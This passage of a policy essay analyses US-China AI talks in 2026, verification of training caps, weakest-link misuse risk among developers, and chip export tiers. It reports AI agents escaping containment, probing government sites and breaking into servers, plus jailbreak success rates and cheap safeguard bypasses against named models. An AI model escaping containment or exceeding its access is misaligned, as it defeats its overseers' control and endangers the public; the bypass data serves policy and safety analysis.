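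Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to produce agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development but only modestly constrain America's, an imbalance China would presumably notice.

The collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues includes the idea of an "AI cartel", which would restrict the supply of dangerous capability to keep it among its members, much as oil cartels restrict supply to keep prices high. The comparison suggests that an AI cartel might fail because its members would gain by cheating, as oil producers do when they secretly sell more than their quotas. For example, a Chinese developer that published a more powerful model would win users all over the world.

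Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, and the columnist Thomas Friedman proposed in September 2025 that the United States and China build a common "adjudicator" into AI systems to check their actions against shared rules. If both countries refused to admit AI products without it, exporters everywhere would have to comply. The two countries would thus jointly enforce the rules through trade, without needing inspectors in countries such as Brazil or India. But each government would have to trust software that the other had helped write, and a hidden flaw in it would affect everyone's systems at once.

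MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 is the most detailed proposal for a jointly led treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about one five-hundredth of the estimated total for Grok 4. It would also put nearly all AI chips in monitored sites and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's models. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

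A joint project would end the race if both countries put their best researchers and chips into it. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, had a similar aim for atomic energy and proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous facility. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the new controls were working. An AI project would face the same suspicion, and any participant could also leave with a copy of the model.

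### What the governments did in 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival of talks to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that it would restrict access to Mythos, which had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. No Chinese institution got access, and Anthropic refused a request from a Chinese think tank.

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University (2026). Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry described the result more loosely, as an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI.

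The first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry announced it in a list of trade news, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports. This was an odd setting, since many advisers had wanted to keep AI safety separate from commercial disputes. On the day Xi arrived at the White House, Trump played down any new rules. According to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), he said of the technology, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said that China agreed.

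Two days later the governments published their agreements. The Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), commits the two countries to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November, and to "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

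Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the American fact sheet described the same two commitments but called them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The White House said both sides had agreed on this name, which Trump prefers, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Trump uses "SI" for the technology in general, so the name is not evidence that the two governments have agreed on anything about superintelligence in the usual sense.

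Bessent gave the fullest account of the American plans on 10 November. The two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary mentioned neither topic, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. No one had said who would staff the incident channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert.

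The OpenAI model's break-in to Australian government servers, apparently in June during an internal exercise, shows why these gaps matter. No Chinese system was involved, but one could have been, and it is unclear whether Washington should have told Beijing. If each side reports only accidents that directly affect the other, both will learn of this kind of danger from the newspapers, but requiring them to report every strange test result would soon fill the channel with trivia. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

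Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year, three days after Washington had tightened its restrictions on chips. According to Xinhua's Russian-language account, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely to prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records that they also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". In Chinese diplomacy this phrase describes the whole relationship, including trade, so its meaning is much broader than the absence of reasons to strike first.

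Trump then told NBC that the two leaders thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account doesn't describe any specific safety mechanism either, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

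The next day Bessent was more definite, saying that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he said that no *major* military operation should start without a human. The first version would rule out a drone that picks its own targets, while the second would allow thousands of such drones if an officer had approved the operation. On 28 November, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

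The new understanding goes further than the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But both governments announced the 2024 statement, while the details of the new understanding come from an American cabinet member on television.

It is unclear whether the dialogue's promised November session took place. Neither government had announced a date by 17 November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may count the presidents' conversation there as the November exchange. Neither side seems to have announced a separate meeting of experts.

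Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs are the main unresolved issue, and neither government has published an AI agenda for the meeting. The summit is unlikely to produce global rules, because the American hosts have been asking G20 members since September not to create new institutions for governing AI, as Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026). Canada has signalled that it will argue for more attention to safety. A bilateral step, such as naming the people who will answer the incident channel, would be compatible with the American position.

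### Verifying a limit on training

None of the 2026 commitments needs inspectors. A cap on training would, since a government that secretly exceeded it might gain a decisive lead.

The level of the cap would determine how hard it is to verify. An H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a well-run training project gets perhaps 40 percent of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days. The table shows what a developer would need to finish a run in 30 days, allowing 1.4 kilowatts per chip for the server and cooling.

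| Size of the training run | Chips needed for 30 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | about 1,000 | 1.4 MW |
| 10²⁵ operations | about 10,000 | 14 MW |
| 10²⁶ operations | about 100,000 | 140 MW |
| 10²⁷ operations | about 1 million | 1,400 MW |

**Power and heat.** Satellites and electricity records would probably reveal a secret site using 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. They would be much less likely to reveal one using 1.4 megawatts, which many ordinary factories exceed. A cheat willing to wait could also spread the larger training run over a year, and would then need only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts.

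Under chip accounting, each side would declare its chips, and inspectors would check the declarations against production and sales records. This is fairly easy for chips not yet made, because so few factories can make them, but much harder for chips already in use. Little more than 1 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates has been smuggled into China would be enough for the year-long secret training run. America would therefore need a far more accurate count of China's chips than anyone has now before it could rely on a cap at 10²⁶ operations.

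MIRI's draft deals with small hidden clusters by requiring registration of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Sixty groups of that size, secretly connected, could reach it in a month, so inspectors would have to look for links between sites as well as for chips.

Inspectors can count chips and examine cables at declared data centres. If they visited a random tenth of the sites each month and always recognised a forbidden run, they would have a 27 percent chance of catching a three-month run and a 72 percent chance of catching a year-long one. Visiting half the sites each month would raise the chance of catching the three-month run to 88 percent. Frequent inspection therefore makes slow cheating at declared sites risky, and power monitoring does the same for fast cheating at secret sites.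 A slow run at a small secret site could escape both, so an agreement would also need a right to inspect suspicious places at short notice.

The two countries would have to accept foreign inspectors at their most valuable facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, when American inspectors were permanently stationed outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors outside a plant in Utah. But those inspectors only had to identify missiles as they left the gate. An inspector at a data centre might learn something about how its owner trains models, and even a few hints could be valuable.

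**Networks and workloads.** A chip running a model for customers looks the same from outside as one training a forbidden model. Training has traditionally needed very fast connections among thousands of chips, so inspectors could limit the links between groups of servers, which would restrict each group to smaller jobs. This method is becoming less effective. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a training technique in which groups of chips communicate about 500 times less often. Much of reinforcement learning also consists of generating answers, so it resembles ordinary use.

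The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested a more direct method in 2023. Chips would record occasional snapshots of the model during training, and inspectors would later re-run randomly chosen segments of the training to check that the developer had described it honestly. The chips would have to resist tampering by their owner, which might be a government with highly skilled engineers, and the inspectors would need a computer that neither side could use to steal the other's model.

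Governments could begin to count new chips and watch large sites within months if they wanted to. On-site inspection mainly needs permission and trained staff. Tamper-resistant monitoring of what chips compute is the least ready, but a cap on a particular kind of training, such as automated AI research, would depend on it most. Any cap would also have to fall over time. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability each year, a fixed cap permits the equivalent of an eightfold larger run after three years.

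### The case for two managers

The two governments share an interest in keeping control of their AI. An AI that escaped an American laboratory could damage China as badly as the United States. In the race game described earlier, this shared risk makes mutual restraint possible if both governments think it is high enough. The leaders' repeated statements about human control suggest that they take the risk somewhat seriously, though they give up nothing by making them.

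Two parties can also keep an agreement more easily than ten. In the earlier model of repeated cooperation, two players could tolerate slower detection of cheating than three. But having few parties can't sustain an agreement if cheating could bring one of them an advantage so decisive that the others could no longer retaliate.

Together, the United States and China would also have the power to enforce rules on everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that about 82 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in one of the two countries. If both refused to sell chips to a country that ignored the limits, that country would find it very hard to reach the frontier. The two countries might therefore be able to hold back new competitors with little violence.

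The two countries would need that power fairly soon. By Gan's illustrative numbers, a third country six months behind would catch up about a year after they both stopped, so they would have about a year to bring it into the agreement. Joint denial would come too late for any capability already available in an open-weight model.

### Obstacles

Many people in Washington and Beijing think the other side wants a deal to help it win. When news of the planned talks emerged in July, Chinese commentators said Washington was asking for them because it feared losing its lead, and predicted more controls on Chinese AI (Asia Times, 2026). In the interview announcing the military understanding, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said America's best defence was to stay ahead. The controls tightened in November, which must have confirmed the commentators' suspicions.

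Good verification reduces how much the United States and China need to trust each other. But it takes years to build and works only if both countries allow it, so they need some trust to begin with.

**Trump's opposition to global rules.** In Shenzhen, Trump again rejected global regulation that could stifle AI. This rules out a world body more clearly than it rules out joint management with China. Trump dislikes international institutions but likes deals between strong leaders, so he might find a private arrangement with Xi quite attractive. He has also shown some flexibility, moving from leaving the technology "exactly where it is" in September to "minimum guardrails" in November. But he could change position again just as quickly, and an informal understanding between two leaders may not outlast either of them.

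**Private developers.** The companies that build the models aren't parties to these arrangements, but the US government has shown that it can act quickly to restrict them. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable, the government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public entirely until the government relented. The Chinese government presumably has at least as much power over its own companies. But an order about who may use a model is much easier to enforce than one about what a company may train in private. American developers could also challenge a training limit in court or lobby Congress against it.

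Other countries would resent joint management because they would lose the right to build frontier AI without having had a say, while their citizens would still bear the risks. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it divided the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, and France and China stayed out until 1992. Middle powers would have similar complaints about an AI treaty, and some of them control inputs that the US and China need.

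China has a particular reason to worry about joining the United States in restricting what AI other countries can have, because doing so would damage its claim to speak for them. It formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July, and its developers have won users abroad by giving their models away. MacCarthy and Schonander think the United States shouldn't even use the talks to press China on open models, because China would see it as an attempt to hold back its industry.

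The United States and China would start from unequal positions in any agreement to limit AI training, so they would disagree about where to set the limits. Suppose America's largest training run uses 10 units of compute and China's uses 3. Freezing both at their current levels would preserve America's lead indefinitely. A shared cap of 10 would let China catch up while America stood still, and a shared cap of 3 would end America's lead at once. Washington would prefer the freeze, and Beijing would prefer either shared cap. Even under an equal cap on training, America would have roughly seven times as much compute for running copies of its models, so China might also demand a cap on total compute.

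The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had the same difficulty. It allowed the United States, Britain and Japan battleships in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3, which stopped an expensive arms race for more than a decade. Many Japanese officers regarded the ratio as a humiliation, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. An unequal agreement can pause an arms race, but the weaker side has to believe it would do worse without one. China's leaders might believe this if they expected automated AI research to widen America's lead, but they would have little reason to sign if they expected to close the gap by themselves.

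An agreement between two governments could also entrench both of them at home, even if it kept the peace.

### Talks without trading chips for safety

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes to avoid most of these obstacles through "parallel" discussions and actions. Each side would tell the other about the dangers it has found and the precautions it uses, then do what it thinks best for itself. The United States wouldn't test its models in exchange for Chinese testing or loosen chip controls in exchange for Chinese restraint. MacCarthy and Schonander adopt this approach and cite the 2024 nuclear statement as an example, because neither Biden's nor Xi's decision to keep humans in control depended on the other's.

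The proposal doesn't need much trust because it contains no commitments that either side could break. It also lets people who disagree about chip controls support the same talks. McGuire, for example, wants much tougher export controls to maximise America's lead, but thinks they are compatible with cooperation on safety. The events of November fit this view, since the leaders discussed AI safety at the summit despite the new chip restrictions three days earlier.

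But they agreed on very little, and separation seems unlikely to survive a more demanding commitment. Parallel action works for precautions that each side would take alone. Limits that a country would accept only if its rival did too, such as a cap on training, need a conditional promise that each side can check. China would also want something in return for accepting a cap that left it behind, most obviously chips. Narrow talks are therefore unlikely to lead to a condominium if the two governments never go beyond them.

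Talks between American and Chinese experts could change what their governments want. Restraint in the race game can break down when the two governments disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Experts who compared test results might bring the governments' estimates of that risk closer together, although if they concluded that the risk was low, both governments would have more reason to race. Both sides would have to send technical specialists. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, America did so, but China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into trade.

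Technical talks could also help prepare for verification without committing anyone to a limit. In 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests, before their governments had agreed to ban any. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed five years later, banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. A first agreement on AI might similarly cap only training runs too large to hide.

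## Preventing misuse when every one of a few developers must succeed

A cap on the largest training runs wouldn't stop a terrorist from asking an existing model for help. Preventing that depends on every developer's safeguards, which makes it a weakest-link problem.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed this kind of problem long before modern AI. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a *public good*, which benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it, is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other possibilities. If x₁ to xₙ are the individual contributions and X is what the whole community gets, the rules are

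total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

weakest link: X = the smallest of x₁ to xₙ

best shot: X = the largest of x₁ to xₙ

Villagers who pile sandbags onto a single wall face a total-effort problem. Families who each maintain their own stretch of a sea wall around an island face a weakest-link problem, because the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. The search for a vaccine is a best-shot problem, because one success is enough for everybody.

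Preventing models from helping with a biological weapon is close to a pure weakest-link problem, since an attacker needs only one model and will use the least protected. Fraud and propaganda do harm through volume, so each developer that blocks some of this misuse reduces the total harm. But criminals can move to a laxer provider, and if that provider can serve them all, fraud becomes a weakest-link problem too. Finding software flaws for defenders to fix is a best-shot problem, because only one developer's model needs to find each flaw.

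The rule also affects how hard people try. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, argued that people should be least tempted to leave the work to others in weakest-link problems and most tempted in best-shot ones, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. A family with a low stretch of sea wall can't rely on its neighbours' higher stretches. This would be good news for AI if every developer lost equally from a failure, but a developer that wins customers by refusing fewer requests has a reason to keep its safeguards weak.

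### One careless developer among five

Let p₁ be the chance that the first developer's safeguards fail disastrously in a given year, p₂ the same chance for the second developer, and so on. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one of n developers fails is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

| Risk at each of four developers | Risk at the fifth | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
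| 1% | 30% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 30% | 31% |
| 1% | 15% | 18% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% |

Halving the risk at all four careful developers lowers the total by just over one percentage point, while halving it at the careless one lowers it by more than 14. About 35 developers with a 1 percent risk each would create as much danger as the single developer with a 30 percent risk. The risk at the least careful developer therefore matters more than the number of developers, although a regulator has fewer companies to persuade when the group is small.

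Real failures overlap, because a trick that gets around one model's safeguards often works on others. The overlap hardly matters in the example above, where the total risk would still be 30 percent if the careful developers failed only when the careless one did. It matters much more if the developers are equally careful. Five developers with a 5 percent risk each create a total risk of 23 percent if their failures are independent, but only 5 percent if they always fail together.

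The formula also leaves out capability. A badly protected model adds no risk if it is too weak to help an attacker, so the weakest link is the worst-protected model among those capable enough to be dangerous.

### How well the safeguards hold up

Leading American developers publish frameworks that describe which dangers they test for and what precautions they will take. OpenAI has two: the *Preparedness Framework* sets out its own approach, including where it goes beyond the law, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* uses legal definitions, such as thresholds for training compute. Frameworks are promises, so outside tests are better evidence of how safe the models are.

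In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get around the safeguards of four models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. The British government's AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on hacking and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers examined an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

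| Model | Tester and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, July 2026 | Safeguards held |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, July 2026 | Each broke for under $300 |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Safeguards did not prevent offensive hacking |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | Simple attacks succeeded 64 to 100% of the time |
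| GPT-6.2 Astra | Gray Swan, November 2026 | 1.4% of attempts succeeded for chemical weapons, 2.9% for biological |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Gray Swan, November 2026 | 5.7% for chemical weapons, 6.2% for biological |

The weak links in July included Google and xAI, so the problem is not limited to Chinese companies or open weights. Even the low percentages in November are less reassuring than they look, because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made fifty would have a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once at a success rate of 1.4 percent per attempt, and a 95 percent chance at 5.7 percent. A company can notice a customer who tries fifty times and close the account, but nobody can cut off someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

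Anthropic's researchers work for a competitor of Z.ai and reported that the same attacks failed against Claude, so their result deserves some caution. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had already found the previous version's safeguards and security "mixed". Z.ai says it gave GLM-5.3 several layers of protection. According to Baptista and Chen, these include screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring work on Z.ai's own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out.

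Closed developers can fix problems that testers find. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its outer filters switched off and found that it rarely refused a set of dangerous biology requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that before releasing the model on 17 November, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. The version with its normal filters on had refused the requests throughout, so the fault was in a second layer of protection. Britain's institute has also sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes.

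Good safeguards also inconvenience honest users. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests of models from ten developers in October and early November. One Anthropic model initially answered only about 37 percent of harmless biology questions, which rose to about 57 percent in early November. A biologist whose model keeps refusing ordinary questions may switch to a competitor's, which gives the competitor a reason to keep its safeguards loose.

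### Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In July, Kimi K3's limited ability partly made up for its poor safeguards. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. It completed all 32 steps in only one of ten attempts.

Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, was much better at hacking, so Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from its training. The company said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. In Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent, and the original K3 had solved 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

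The cut therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. It doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but an attacker often needs to exploit only one flaw. If a target has two flaws and the model's chances of exploiting each are independent, the model would break in 96 percent of the time with the cut and 99 percent without it.

Attackers could also switch models. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's test, so the cut lowered the best score available from these two models by about five points, not nine and a half. To lower that score further, Moonshot and DeepSeek would both have to hold back.

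Removing knowledge from a model, unlike teaching it to refuse, leaves no hidden ability for someone to unlock without further training. Moonshot removed too little to get much of this benefit, and K3.1 Pro's refusals don't make up for it. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model refused nearly all direct requests for help with an attack, but that its safeguards were easy to get around.

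### Raising the weakest member

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing information is useful when every developer must prevent misuse, because a company that has paid to develop a defence can pass it on to the others for almost nothing.

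But sharing helps only companies that want better safeguards and don't know how to build them. Google had belonged to the Forum for three years when FAR.AI's testers broke Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards for under $300. Neither xAI nor the Chinese developers were among the six that signed.

A shared standard puts more pressure on a developer that lags behind. FAR.AI published a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" with its test results. The standard includes only defences that at least some leading developers already use in their products, so it is hard for the others to call it impractical. Anthropic has asked for a common standard on safeguards against hacking, and OpenAI says it will work on voluntary standards with other frontier laboratories "with or without government support". Neither proposal gives an unwilling company much reason to take part.

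California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

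These laws require openness more than safety. A developer has to say what it will do and then do it, but California doesn't require a developer's safeguards to withstand a $300 attack. A company could comply more easily with a weak framework than with a demanding one. The penalties are also small. New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about 40 minutes of the $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2025.

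Still, outsiders can test a company against its published framework, and false statements become a legal risk. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois has gone further, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If auditors used something like FAR.AI's standard and it cut the careless developer's risk from 30 to 5 percent, the total risk in the five-developer example would fall from 33 to 9 percent.

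### Antitrust, outsiders and escape clauses

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing technical details about attacks carries little legal risk, and in 2015 Congress gave companies specific protection for sharing information about cyber threats. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier because it restricts what customers can buy. An agreement on minimum safeguards falls in between, and a court would weigh its benefits against any harm to competition.

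Companies can't count on safety to excuse an agreement not to compete. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. Competitors may, however, lobby together for a law that would restrict them all. The leading laboratories did something similar in the summer of 2026 with a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* mentions.

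If a sixth developer, in another country, also has a 30 percent risk, the total risk for all six is 53 percent. A law that brings the careless domestic developer down to 5 percent reduces the total to 36 percent. The law is well worth having, but most of the remaining risk comes from a company it can't reach. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) makes a similar point about relying on safeguards that developers control while Chinese open-weight models grow more popular.

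Foreign governments can at least test such a model without its developer's permission. Britain and America published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after its release and shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. Three months later, Moonshot decided to trim its next model. It is unclear whether the assessment influenced that decision, but public tests are one of the few ways to pressure a company abroad. The planned exchanges between American and Chinese officials on testing methods might be another.

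Even when a developer can't be influenced, others can still hinder attackers. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) considers mistakes by distributors and governments as well as by developers. A company that hosts open models for paying customers can screen requests regardless of what the original developer did. Screening doesn't stop attackers who have their own chips, but it reduces the number of people who can use the worst-protected model without any checks.

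Some developers' safety commitments depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, say publicly what it is doing, and judge that relaxing the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause, and the February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also described its precautions as recommendations for the industry, since they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them.

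OpenAI's clause could soon change, because the company has been rewriting its framework since August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Lowering standards under such clauses increases the total risk, although the weakest-link rule seems to justify them because extra care achieves little when another company is careless. If the four careful developers in the example each let their risk rise from 1 to 5 percent, the total goes from 33 to 43 percent. If the careless developer later improved to 1 percent, the total would be 19 percent instead of 5. One company lowering its standards could also trigger the same clause at the next company, until all of them had fallen to the lowest level.

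### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI had already slowed down once that summer, after the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that in August the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold. Days earlier, Anthropic had cited a 186-page risk report and argued that it didn't need to pause as long as its own safeguards held.

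The second pause followed a containment failure on 20 September. An AI agent practising web searches on a stored copy of the internet found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run, and about five days later it also halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of those models with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company admitting that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't get online. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed.

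OpenAI resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it says that frontier training now has no live internet access and that its strongest models constantly look for ways out of containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also reviews each model before its own staff can use it, and again before release. These changes make an escape from OpenAI less likely but don't reduce the risk at other companies.

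There is little sign that rivals followed. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, but Trump said America would not be "putting on brakes". Each company could therefore say it favoured a general slowdown while it waited for someone to organise one. Reports that Anthropic had delayed its next training run came in late November, nearly two months after OpenAI had resumed training, so they are weak evidence that it was following OpenAI's example.

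The September pause was also too short to be a hard test. It lasted eleven days, when the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the frontier, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than seven weeks after resuming. OpenAI's new monitoring may be a bigger sacrifice, since The Next Web reports that it uses 20 percent of compute. If that means a fifth of OpenAI's chips, and its compute quadruples every year, the monitoring keeps the company about two months behind where it would otherwise be for as long as it stays in place, a delay that a competitor without such monitoring avoids.

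## Tiered access to chips and models, and rival technology blocs

A developer that doesn't fully trust its safeguards can be more selective about its customers, and a government can limit who buys the chips its companies design. Together they can ration chips, rented computing power and the use of finished models.

Suppliers can withdraw some kinds of access faster than others. An embargo on chips affects only future purchases, whereas the owner of a data centre can cut off a tenant within a day and a developer can close a customer's account in minutes. But losing access to a model usually does less lasting damage than losing access to chips, because the customer can switch to an open-weight model that is a few months behind. A country that can't buy Nvidia's chips, by contrast, may not find another supplier with enough to sell.

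Access tiers also differ from blocs because a leading country assigns others to a tier and can move them without asking, whereas countries join a bloc by agreement and keep rivals out. Singapore is a founding member of America's main technology bloc, yet in November 2026 the United States made it harder to ship chips there.

### Who may buy chips and who may rent them

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In its last days in office, the Biden administration extended the licensing system to the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sets out this rule and sorts countries into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. The strict limits on China and other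 countries under American arms embargoes stayed in place. Buyers in all other countries, including India and Brazil, could buy a limited amount.

American rules measure chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a buyer in the middle group could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. Larger orders counted against a national allocation of roughly 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, although companies that accepted strict security measures could get far more. By the estimates used earlier for training runs, 50,000 chips in one place could match the compute behind Grok 4 in about ten months, so the allocation would have kept these countries behind the frontier without shutting them out of AI.

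The rule also required data centre owners in partner countries who used its main exemption to promise not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted open weights and put no new limits on using closed models over the internet.

Companies never had to comply with the rule, because Donald Trump's administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, that it would rescind it. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists the accompanying guidance, which covered smuggling, the use of chips to train models, and China's own advanced chips. Biden's officials had worried about how many chips other countries would get. In July Trump, whose officials worried that those countries would buy from China, ordered a programme to promote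 exports. Under it, the government invites groups of American companies to offer foreign customers a complete "technology stack" of chips, cloud services, models and applications, and helps with financing and diplomacy.

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to review sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to users in China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) include testing by an independent American laboratory, checks on remote users, and proof that the sales won't delay American orders. Shipments of a chip to China also can't exceed half of its shipments to American users, which limits China to a third of the two countries' combined supply. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) adds that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect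 a 25 percent tariff.

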